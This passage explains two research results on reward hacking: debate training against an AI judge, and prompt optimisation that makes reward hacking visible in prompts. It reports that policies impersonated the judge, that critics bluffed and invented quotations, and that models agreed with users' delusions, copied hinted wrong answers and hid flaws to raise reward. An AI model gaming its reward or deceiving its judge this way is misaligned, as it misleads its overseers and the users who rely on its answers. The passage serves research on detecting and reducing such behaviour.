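Developers can also give the judge an opposing argument instead of changing the reward formula. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon surpassed the judge.

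The policy wrote a solution as the solver, then argued against it as the critic. The judge then read the problem, the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Both roles trained the same parameters, and neither reward used the true answer.

The researchers compared this with ordinary AI feedback, where the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the true answers.

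| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. More usefully, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward rose, so reaching 72.6% required stopping at the right time, which developers can't easily identify without true answers to check against.

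The judge's verdicts also stayed about as accurate under debate, but steadily got worse without it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions written for the judge alone included text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, solutions from late in training contained no such impersonation, although they still contained shortcuts.

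The two-point improvement in peak accuracy is less certain than the researchers' estimate suggests. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the figure too high. They ran judge-only training three times, debate four times with varying settings, and training on true answers once.

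Debate also needed a word limit. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

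Their own critic wasn't especially honest either. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but got no reward for doing so, and late in training it rarely did. It found real gaps in some solutions, but for others it raised minor objections to the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single criticism.

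Other changes didn't help. A judge that chose between two solutions was easier to exploit than one that assessed a single solution. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Using a frozen critic instead of training it alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

Debate takes more computation than ordinary AI feedback. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so the policy took longer to reach its peak.

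Mathematics is a favourable test of debate because each problem has a definite answer and a critic can point to a specific mistake. For bookings, a critic that sees only the conversation can't check whether a reference number is real. A critic that can read the booking record can show decisively that no booking exists under that number, but a program could make the same check with less computation. Debate might be more useful for advice that is hard to check automatically, such as whether five minutes is enough to change trains. In such cases, though, a confident wrong objection could also persuade the judge, and the experiment didn't include tasks where correctness is a matter of opinion.

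### Optimising the prompt instead

Developers can also raise the score without changing the model's parameters, by improving its system prompt, the instructions it reads before every conversation. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a method called GEPA, in which a strong language model reads some of the prompted model's replies and their rewards, then proposes a revised prompt. If the new prompt raises the average reward on the same examples, GEPA tests it further and adds it to a collection of candidates for the next round.

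One study compared GEPA with reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the model could earn rewards by agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In another, it could copy wrong answers hinted at in multiple-choice questions. In the third, it had to build a chain of words and criticise its own work, but could score better by hiding the flaws.

Prompts that produced frequent reward hacking often described the trick in plain words. The written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning described such tricks less consistently. When the researchers had a language model delete the offending instructions, hacking decreased and the true reward rose, while the flawed reward fell. A developer who found "always confirm the booking and give a reference number" in a prompt could delete it just as easily, whereas PPO would encode the same habit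 across billions of parameters.

Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many replies from the model as prompt optimisation to reach its final performance. At those ratios, a PPO run with 320,000 replies would correspond to a GEPA run with 2,000 to 16,000. But in two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning's reward.

The comparison favours prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can perform without reasoning, so the tricks didn't need to appear in its written reasoning. In most of their GEPA runs, they explicitly asked for reward-hacking strategies, though prompts still seemed easier to monitor without that request. They also told the model that cleaned the prompts which trick to remove, whereas a developer may not know what to look for. A few prompts caused hacking without describing it. The method can also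 miss bad habits that the model already has, since these can appear without any instruction in the prompt.

The defect-finding system that Wahi described shows that readable instructions don't prevent over-optimisation. Wahi also notes that a small edit can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the text. Limiting the number of edits therefore doesn't limit drift the way a KL penalty does.

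Developers who still want to use PPO could run prompt optimisation first to see what the judge rewards. If the highest-scoring prompts instruct the model to sound certain or not to mention failed bookings, the developers can correct the judge before training the policy against it.
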